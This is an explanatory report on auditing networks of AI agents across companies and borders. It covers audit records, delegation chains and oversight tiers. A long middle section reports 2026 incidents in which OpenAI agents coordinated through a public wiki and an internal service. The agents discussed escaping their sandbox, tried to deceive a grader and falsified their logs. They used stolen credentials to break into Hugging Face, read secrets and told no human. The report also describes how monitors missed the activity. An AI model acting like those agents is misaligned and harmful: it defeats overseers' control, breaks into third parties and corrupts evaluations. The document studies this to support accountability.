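# Auditing networks of AI agents that cross organisations and borders

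## Agents, audits and the borders between them

An audit of a network of AI agents examines, against a stated standard, what the linked agents did, whether anyone had permitted it and who is accountable for the result. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process claims, and an agent at one company can pass work to an agent at another, sometimes in another country. When something goes wrong, an auditor faces three difficulties. Different companies hold the records, which often cannot be linked. The harm may come from the combined actions of many agents, so that no single agent's record shows it. And an investigating authority can usually compel only the people and companies within its own territory.

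### From one agent to a chain of them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model with two layers of software around it. The model does the planning. The "harness" turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model, and the "scaffold" adds particular tools, memory and services. ("Planning" here means only producing output that would count as planning if a person had written it.) This feedback lets an agent try another approach when one fails, so nobody can tell from its instructions alone what it did.

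A tool is any function that the harness can run for the model, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The model writes the name of the tool and the details of the call, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. Calling another agent looks much the same to the caller, which sends a request and gets a result back. But a second loop handles the request, with its own model, its own tools and perhaps further agents to call.

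Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, even if nobody designed them to interact and they never exchange messages. Reid and colleagues retell a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents came across the file and took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, while people kept telling them it did not exist.

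The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Responsibility also depends on the provider, which develops the model or AI system, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A delegation chain is the sequence of agents that hand on a task together with the authority to do it. At each handover, a detail of the task can be lost or the authority can grow. Agents tend to accept requests from other agents as legitimate, so an agent without permission to do something can get it done by asking an agent that has permission. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that in a long chain it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect the person at the start to audit an agent many steps away, and that nobody may be accountable as a result.

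### A booking across four countries

Suppose a company in Germany has an agent that books business travel. An employee asks it for a refundable return ticket to Chicago for no more than €1,500. The agent hires a travel service in the United States by sending the request to that service's agent. The American agent asks a pricing agent in Singapore for fares, picks one, and instructs a payment agent in Ireland to charge the German company's card. The next morning the employee finds a charge of €1,900 for a non-refundable ticket.

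The chain runs from the employee to the German agent and on to the American one, where it forks. Singapore and Ireland never exchange a message. Each company keeps its own part of the story:

| Company | What its records can show | State that can compel it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, Germany | The employee's request, the €1,500 limit, the message sent to the travel service and the confirmation that came back | Germany |
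| Travel service, United States | The request as it arrived, the fares compared, the choice made and the instruction to pay | United States |
| Pricing service, Singapore | The query, and the fares and conditions sent in reply | Singapore |
| Payment service, Ireland | The instruction, the authority that came with it, the amount and the time of the charge | Ireland |

The price limit may have been missing from the German agent's message, or the American agent may have received it and ignored it. The German and American records together would show which happened, if both companies kept the full text. The Irish record would show a correctly executed payment in either case.

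The last column covers jurisdiction to enforce, which is a state's power to compel people or seize evidence, and assumes that each company has offices and servers only in its home country. Jurisdiction to prescribe, the power to make rules, is wider. Germany and the European Union can make rules for a foreign company that sells to customers in Germany, so the American travel service may have to obey German, EU and American law. A German investigator still cannot search the travel service's servers without consent or help from the American side. Germany and Ireland share EU law, which makes cooperation between them easier. The Singapore company is the most remote, since its customer is the American service and it may never have learned that a German buyer existed.

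### Audit, monitoring and testing

Before an agent is released, testers can inspect its code and settings and put it through trials, but they cannot observe what it will do in service. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs so that someone can step in, and it covers only the software that the watcher controls. An audit comes afterwards and can combine evidence from several systems, though it cannot recreate what nobody captured. Building on this difference in timing, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that an organisation that wants to hold anyone accountable later has to prepare before and during the run. They reserve the word "auditability" for the property that makes this possible, which is that a system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence.

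Monitoring software can supply much of that evidence. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human to review. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, and it wrote a signed record of every call. The blocking result is weak evidence of how Aegis would handle new kinds of attack. The timing result is more useful, because it removes delay as an excuse for not keeping records. But the records identified only the agent that made a call and the session it belonged to, not the full chain of requests behind it. If the Irish payment company ran such a program, it would have a detailed record of the charge but might still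 not know who first asked for the ticket.

### What an audit has to establish

An auditor has to find out what happened, whether it was allowed, who is responsible, and what the system as a whole produced. Nian and colleagues address the first three questions with an audit verdict made up of five entries, (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* the finding on whether it complied with a policy, *r* the responsible component or chain, and *σ* the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. They argue that all five are necessary and that proposed additions, such as speed or privacy, either fall under one of the five or limit how an audit may work. Their conclusion is partly true by definition, since they derive the need for these entries from the form of verdict they chose. The entries are still a good checklist, and omitting any of them visibly weakens an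 audit.

A log can record an agent's actions but omit the context an auditor needs. For example, it may show that an agent read customer records and sent an email, but not that a policy check blocked the first version, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a human approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get round the rule.

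An auditor may find that an action complied with a rule, that it did not, or that the record is insufficient to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant log entry, compliance with it is undecidable from the record, however many events the log contains. In the booking example, a payment log with no field for fare conditions could hold a million entries and still not show whether any of the tickets was refundable.

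Permission also changes with time. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchase in which a buyer's agent may spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, its principal cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. For this reason, *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) requires that an independent reviewer be able to determine whether each access to data was authorised when it occurred, whether any agent passed on more authority than it had, and whether the accesses taken together stayed within policy. The last check matters because accesses that are individually permitted can together violate policy. For example, a fare query, a hotel query and a card payment may each be harmless but together disclose where a company's negotiator will be next week.

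Reid and colleagues divide responsibility into two parts: finding the agent whose action caused the outcome, and tracing that agent to an accountable principal. The search for a cause can fail because the record has gaps, because a complete record does not make clear which step was decisive, or because no single step was. The link to a principal breaks when, for example, several people's agents share one set of login credentials. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of who is accountable when agent B deletes a file at agent A's request. Its remedy is to log every such request with the caller's identity, the task, the authorisation used, the time and the outcome. The log establishes who asked whom, but how blame is divided between A's principal and B's depends on contract and law.

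Collective behaviour, meaning a pattern in what a group of agents does that cannot be found by examining any one of them, is harder to fit into this scheme. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that errors which are acceptable in isolation can compound in a network, and that groups of agents may develop dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any member. Suppose that the Singapore pricing agent and its competitors keep adjusting to one another's fares until travellers pay more than they would in a competitive market. An audit of the German booking alone would find nothing wrong with the fare, because every agent has followed its instructions and no log shows a fault.

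Nian and colleagues propose that in such cases an auditor should recover the web of interacting agents instead of a single chain. This would identify the participants, but an auditor also needs a standard for the group's result and someone accountable for it. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on AI agents in regulated finance, concludes that it is not feasible to verify that no gap in responsibility remains, and recommends assigning each of the system's capabilities to a named human role in advance. A bank can do this because its board assigns the roles, but the four companies in the booking have no common board.

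### Who can see and stop what

How much one organisation can do depends on the governance it shares with the others. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, either by mutual agreement or on a platform's terms. An open environment has no common authority, and participants share standards only where they adopt them voluntarily.

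| Tier | What one organisation can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Every agent and every link, provided that it keeps the logs | Any agent in the system |
| Federated | Its own agents, plus whatever the shared rules oblige others to disclose | Its own agents; a platform operator may be able to slow or suspend other participants' agents |
| Open | Its own agents and the messages that reach them, often without knowing who is behind the other side | Its own agents only; no one can enforce a shutdown across the network |

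Even in the singular tier, full authority does not guarantee full control, because agents can act faster than staff can review them, and sub-agents may keep running after someone has shut down the agent that started them. In the federated tier, a company may have complete logs of its own agents and still miss the wider pattern of activity they are part of. It also cannot undo a deal alone once the other side has shipped goods or taken payment. Reid and colleagues compare this tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because an international framework connects them. Open environments have no equivalent framework yet. The technical standards for issuing and checking an agent's identity are mature, but there is no widely trusted body to issue the credentials.

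If all four companies in the booking example work through one travel platform with common terms, the booking is federated. If the American agent found the Singapore pricing service in a public directory a minute earlier and the two companies have no agreement, that link is open. The whole booking is then only as well protected as its weakest link, and perhaps no one in Germany has noticed. A company can also leave the singular tier without changing anything itself. For example, a customer service agent built to talk to people becomes part of a multi-agent system when a customer sends an agent to talk to it.

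### How widely organisations use agents

Figures for the share of organisations using AI agents in 2026 range from a few per cent to nearly all, mostly because they measure different things. At the high end, Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl* reports that 96 per cent of organisations use agents "in some capacity", which would presumably include a single trial. The software vendor OutSystems commissioned the survey behind this figure, which covered 1,879 IT leaders in December 2025 and January 2026.

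The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 nations in May and June 2026. Twelve per cent said that their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, so these figures lean towards large companies. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a nationally representative survey. It found that between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used AI of any kind from December 2025 to early May 2026, so the share using agents should be lower.

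There is less evidence on agents that work together. The technology news site DIGIT reports that use of multi-agent workflows on the platform of Databricks, a data company, grew by 327 per cent in four months. This figure covers only one vendor's product and does not show how many organisations are involved. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found that multi-agent coordination by design was still rare in mid-2026, except in coding tools that start several worker agents at once. However, agents acting for different people in the same organisation could already meet by accident in a shared document, calendar or codebase. The consultations covered only a selection of companies, but their findings are compatible with the Databricks figure because a practice can grow quickly from a small base and still be rare.

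Record-keeping lags behind even this early stage of use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the identity-software company Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all environments. An organisation that could do this everywhere except in one old system would not count towards the 28 per cent, so some of the other 72 per cent may have good records for most of what their agents do.

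## What linked agents did unobserved in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents run by the American company OpenAI formed two networks that nobody had designed. One group used a public German-language wiki as a message board. Another used a server inside OpenAI the same way, and about 700 agents from that group then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In both cases, people came across the activity within weeks of its start, but they saw only part of it or did not pass on what they had seen.

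### A message board on a dormant wiki

OpenAI's agents left roughly 18,000 posts on DseWiki, a 25-year-old site for programmers. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The agents had web access because they were working on a web research test. OpenAI had intended to stop them from posting anything, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, but some old wiki software accepted their edits.

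The software developer Simon Willison gives the main dates from the researchers' account in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). On 11 May, agents made test edits on the practice page of one wiki, and on 24 May they started posting lists of links on another, DseWiki. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam. The heaviest use began on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week, or more than one a minute. By 19 June a moderator was deleting the pages. Agents made backup copies, and one posted a notice telling the others where to look if a page disappeared. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst on 1 and 2 July on a different topic.

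Judging by the messages, each task had a time limit, and agents left answers so that others could finish in time. They also exchanged ideas for getting around OpenAI's restrictions, attacking the wiki and posing as its moderators. The researchers acknowledge that they do not fully know what the agents did, so a posted idea is not proof that any agent carried it out.

The published totals depend on what each source counted. ICTbusiness gives about 18,000 posts and nearly 17,000 identified agent edits, while *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives more than 15,000 edits. Nobody knows how many agents took part. The posts carried 3,700 different names, but the agents chose these themselves, and one agent could have used several.

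It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure site. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about it in training. If so, later agents would have known about the wiki from the start, and deletions would not have kept them away. OpenAI had not confirmed this explanation when Willison wrote.

### Who knew about the wiki

The moderator saw the posts first and took them for spam. Stanciuc writes that the activity went undetected until late August, which is true only in the sense that no outsider had recognised it as the work of AI agents before then.

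Someone at OpenAI probably noticed the activity next. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), it stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers inferred that employees had found the messages and shut the agents down. If they are right, somebody at the company knew by early July at the latest. Unnamed insiders told Reuters, which Willison quotes, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. The insiders also said that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

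The public learned of the wiki on 4 September, when independent researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published their findings. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, issued nine days earlier, does not mention the wiki, although it includes a hypothetical example of agents passing one another test answers through a shared web page. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan, the company did not say when it had found out, and argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such events. OpenAI sent a report to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

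Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said about a week after the publication that OpenAI had not been in touch, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The wiki's operators could delete the pages but did not know whose they were, and OpenAI, which knew, apparently never told them.

More sites soon turned up. In the same report, the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff described traces on at least 10 sites, and Von Arx's group had counted credible finds on 23 previously unreported sites. Von Arx warned that every estimate was incomplete. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new finds included activity from before and after the period in the original report. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened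 its servers with millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), an account by a consultant for the Austrian market, stresses that Wikimedia discovered this itself and that OpenAI had not reported it. The link to OpenAI is weaker for these sites than for DseWiki, where the company has confirmed its agents' involvement.

### A second board inside OpenAI

The network behind the Hugging Face attack grew out of a similar habit. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory, a service from which OpenAI's agents installed software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had meant to keep most of its agents apart, but they shared this service and could read what other agents stored there. By 26 May agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach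 the internet.

In early July the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which cleared the message board, and resumed its tests on 7 July. One test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, with certain safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed on the board.

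On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt service and asked for help. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation and relied on AI agents for much of the reading. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

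The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would inspect their records to see how they got each answer. They spent most of the following days looking for ways to fool this grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

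### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board appeared, a second agent with the same task joined it. The second agent had a much larger computing budget left, and the board's founder handed over its notes. The newcomer split the problem into several projects and assigned parts of them to other agents, which often passed pieces on again. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it.

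The agents formed delegation chains, though none of them had authority to delegate. A principal had given each agent one task to do alone. Nobody had put the coordinating agent in charge, and it had no more permission than the agents that followed its instructions.

Some of the work required agents to risk their own tasks. A few looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to try experiments that might crash them. One agent promised to run such a test, then hesitated. Another wrote that its score was already lost, but the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent then decided to go ahead, according to its reasoning text (the output a model produces before it acts), but METR could not confirm that it did. Other agents did crash or disable their own runs in this way, which in some cases gave the board useful information.

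The attack on Hugging Face began as another project of this kind. Agents expected to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs there and hoped to learn from them how the grader worked. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board took part, and later arrivals brought the total to about 700.

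That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours the agents went from controlling one process on a server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 production workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained access to production credentials and limited internal data.

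At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but does not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Part of the decline was therefore not caused by anyone detecting the attack, and the attack might have gone further without that unexplained stop.

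### Taking on one another's goals

The agents had no common employer directing them, but most ended up working on the same thing. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other runs. Only 25 cited an assignment or the division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. Even so, the numbers suggest that most agents joined because they had adopted the board's theory of how to pass the test, and that direct orders mattered less.

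Many agents took part in the attack after noting that it lay outside their task. One wrote that it should continue because its own task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Others refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that called the activity unethical and left, and one that announced on the board that it was declining.

The agents managed shared work with a small set of signals. HOLD meant wait, GO meant proceed, and VETO registered an objection. An agent could also be named the "owner" of a shared file or server, which others were then supposed to leave alone. In one case, the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but had agreed not to write to the file's location. It announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the copy. The owner later returned and thanked it.

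The signals could also restrain agents. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The first agent dropped the idea, but the break-in continued.

At other times the system worked badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and treated their silence as approval. Agents complained that others were ignoring their requests to pause. In a more serious failure, one agent had stopped because, according to its reasoning, it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the sender had no power to authorise it.

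OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. This is probably because the company had trained its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, a habit it believes carried over to improvised channels.

On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents sent 429 signed messages that day. Valid signatures showed when two messages came from the same agent, but not whether that agent was entitled to tell others to attack a company.

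### No agent told a human

METR searched about 1,300 agent records for any attempt to alert a person and found none. Between three and six agents considered alerting someone. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, and others that they had no way to do it, although none looked for one. A few reported to the board instead. METR may have missed a case, because the search relied on AI classifiers and the records have small gaps, but if an agent had reached a human, there would probably be some trace of it in OpenAI's own account too.

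The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 records, about 7 per cent, contain false outputs that agents inserted as tests. METR found only small and obvious examples, and no case of an agent rewriting an earlier part of its record. The agents were nearly always trying to deceive the automatic grader. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, though some gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they submitted to Hugging Face.

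OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found false outputs in the records OpenAI supplied. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different runs. The discrepancy matters because auditors need a second source to confirm any log that an agent can alter, even slightly.

### Who saw what, and when

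OpenAI's two accounts, METR's report and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* let readers compare what people noticed with what they did about it.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The agents' training and testing continued |
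| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems | They advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | An administrator-level break-in, discovered after the package service failed | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and allowed tests to resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An attack by an autonomous AI agent of unknown origin | It disclosed the attack, having reported it to law enforcement |
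| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's disclosure | It asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual activity involving the package service's credentials | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials and the same outside account in both investigations | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and announced this on 21 July |

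Eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. One OpenAI team had seen agents using the board a month before on-call staff identified it on 27 June. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was.

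The July responders had a server outage and a break-in to deal with, and they fixed the flaw they found. Given what they knew, restarting the tests was reasonable. If they had known that agents had been using the same service to cooperate since May, they would have had a reason to ask whether the agents would try again, which they did within two days of the restart.

The final alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin shutting down the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them, and took control of a group of its research servers. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

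All of this happened under singular governance, which should be the easiest tier to oversee. OpenAI owned the agents and the server where they met, and could stop any run. Hugging Face could see only what reached its own systems. It detected and contained the attack and correctly described the attacker as an AI agent, but could not tell whose it was.

### Would the product safeguards have caught it?

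OpenAI responded to the incident by saying that the safeguards on its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. None of those safeguards was running in these tests. The response covers several measures, and the evidence for them varies.

One is a set of classifiers, programs that screen a model's work for dangerous cybersecurity content. OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' output in the high-risk ExploitGym runs. This is plausible, and METR also thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions, though it did not assess the question. But the task in ExploitGym is to break into software, so a classifier that detects hacking would also flag an agent that was doing the test as instructed. Flagging these runs would therefore be little evidence that it could detect agents leaving their assignments or forming a network. It would have had less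 to flag on the wiki, where much of the traffic consisted of links and test answers.

After the incident, OpenAI also built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a released product. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not say whether the test included messages from other agents. The risk from a network may not fall as much as the risk from each agent, because when tens of thousands are running, a rare act by one can open the way for others. In July a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds followed.

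A third safeguard, called auto-review, has another model check actions that need special permission before they run. OpenAI tried it on a set of records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI recommends this mode to customers, so presumably some of them work without it.

OpenAI's strongest claim is that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning text, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so testing it on the same incident may overstate how well it will work on the next one. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June people received one but let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they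 can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The reply therefore mainly reassures OpenAI's customers. Hugging Face suffered an attack led by a model that OpenAI never intended to release, in a test that deliberately left out the product safeguards. Better oversight of OpenAI's research would have protected Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since extended its reasoning monitors to that work.

### Moltbook, a network in plain view

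Moltbook is a social platform where AI agents post and comment, and everything on it is public by design. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) collected 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments made by 27,269 agents over nine days. They found that 28.7 per cent of the content touched on safety-related themes, and that social engineering accounted for 31.9 per cent of the attacks they identified. They also report that the agents developed forms of government, economies and organised religion within three to five days.

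Public posts show that such things appeared on the platform and how quickly they spread, but they are poor evidence of who was behind them. A person can tell an agent to found a religion, write the text and have the agent post it, or run a hundred accounts, and the resulting posts may look the same as those of a hundred agents acting without instructions. Zhang and colleagues describe the new institutions as spontaneous, but whether they were depends on what the owners had told their agents, which the posts do not record.

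On DseWiki, outsiders had a little more evidence of who ran the agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Nolan, and 98.5 per cent of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, according to ICTbusiness. Anyone can choose such a name or rent space on Azure, so outsiders could not be sure the agents were OpenAI's until the company confirmed it. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could match almost any message to the agent that wrote it, because OpenAI gave them the agents' full records. To do the same for Moltbook, a researcher would need to get registration data from the platform and the owners' instructions to their agents from thousands of separate account holders.

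## Following one task through several organisations

Even if all four companies in the booking example kept perfect logs of their own work, an auditor might be unable to show that the €1,900 charge in Ireland came from an employee's request in Germany. To trace the task, the auditor needs the same few facts from every company and a way to link each company's records to the next.

### What each record has to hold

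Six items are enough to follow a task from one step to the next. The table shows them for the record that the Irish payment company would keep.

| Item | In the Irish record | What the auditor cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity | The payment agent that made the charge | Which of the company's agents acted |
| Its principal | The German company, on whose behalf it paid | Who stands behind the payment |
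| The authority granted | Permission to charge the card, with a limit and an expiry time | Whether the charge was allowed |
| The request received | The American agent's instruction, in full | Whether the payment agent misread a good instruction or followed a bad one |
| The action taken | A charge of €1,900, with the time | Whether the payment matched the instruction |
| A reference to the previous step | The number of the American record that holds the instruction | Which booking the charge belongs to |

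The wording of a request can change as it passes between companies, sometimes on purpose. Reid and colleagues suggest adding a layer of software that paraphrases messages between agents as one way to keep them legible. A company using such software would have to log each message before and after paraphrasing. Reid and colleagues also recommend that every handover include a summary for human reviewers, stating the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the delegated task and the relevant context.

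### A design for linking the records

In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT published *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a design for such records. Their September revision, retitled *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, extends the design to other software that delegates work. It also adds a case much like the one here, in which a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket.

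The design starts with each participant recording its own behaviour. An interaction record holds what people and agents said to one another, such as the employee's request. An action record holds what an agent did to an outside system, such as the charge. A delegation record states who gave authority to whom, for what and until when. An authorisation transition record shows a change in permission, such as when someone raises or withdraws a spending limit. Services also record each request as they received it, regardless of what the agent reported, so the American and Irish companies would hold separate records of the payment instruction.

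Each request carries an "audit context" that links the companies' records into a trail. Suppose the German agent labels the booking T-1. Along with T-1, its message to the travel service includes the number of the record that prompted the message, the agent's identity and the party it acts for. The American agent copies T-1 into its own records and passes it to Singapore and Ireland, each time with the number of its own latest record. An auditor with all four sets of records can then find everything labelled T-1 and follow the record numbers back from the charge to the employee. This requires every company to pass the label on, but nobody has to match the records centrally.

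The design also lets companies use optional independent services to add further evidence. One kind attests to which software produced a record and how that software was configured at the time. Another registers the record in an outside log so that nobody can later deny it existed. A company can also run its own store and exchange records directly with its partners, which is simpler but requires more trust in each company.

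The audit context reveals business information. The Irish company could use the label and the chain of names to learn who took part earlier in the booking and roughly how large the job was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company could replace the chain at its own boundary with a code that only it can decode. This protects its partners and customers, but an auditor then needs the company's cooperation to trace the task past that point. The design also offers no remedy if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

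Their sample records show how one missing field can prevent an auditor from telling whether an agent acted without permission. In one sample, an agent creates a calendar entry at 10:00 using permission to write to the calendar. In another, with the same label, a user approves that permission at 10:02. The agent seems to have acted two minutes too early, but the approval record has no field for the agent whose permission changed, so the user may have been approving a different agent. The samples are only illustrations, and a later version could easily add the field.

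### The draft's standing

The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It expires on 11 March 2027 unless renewed. No IETF working group has adopted it, and no company has to follow it. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to set up a working group, arguing that existing logs, tracing systems and authorisation standards each capture part of what happened but offer no common way to connect the parts across organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

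The proposal also leaves the record formats, the method of passing on the context and the rules for keeping and redacting records to future work. One early reader, the engineer Kieran Sweeney, asked for guidance on chains in which one link uses cookies, API keys (fixed passwords for software) or a company's own session tokens. Such links matter because the design proves authority through OAuth, a common standard for granting software limited access to an account. If the American service used an API key to instruct the Irish one, the label T-1 could still get through, but the proof that the German company had authorised the payment might not.

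### Measuring auditability

Nian and colleagues base a set of measurements on their five-entry audit verdict. They call a run auditable for a given set of rules if seven scores reach thresholds that the deployer sets in advance.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Action Coverage Rate | The share of rule-relevant actions that appear in the record |
| Record Fidelity | The share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
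| Lifecycle Phase Coverage | The share of the run's phases, such as retries, approvals and handovers, that the record covers |
| Gap Burden | How much of the run the record leaves out (lower is better) |
| Structural Policy Decidability Rate | The share of machine-checkable rules for which the record gives a yes or a no |
| Attribution Completeness | The share of actions with a full chain of responsibility |
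| Integrity Strength | Protection against changes, from 0 (none) to 3 (signed entries) |

The two scores can differ for the same task. Suppose the booking consists of six actions: the German request, the American fare query, the Singapore reply, the American choice of fare, the American instruction to pay and the Irish charge. If every company logs its own actions, the Action Coverage Rate is 100 per cent. But if the American service fails to pass on the label, the Singapore reply and the Irish charge cannot be traced to the employee, and Attribution Completeness drops to four out of six, or 67 per cent. A company that reported only its Action Coverage Rate would look fully auditable despite this gap.

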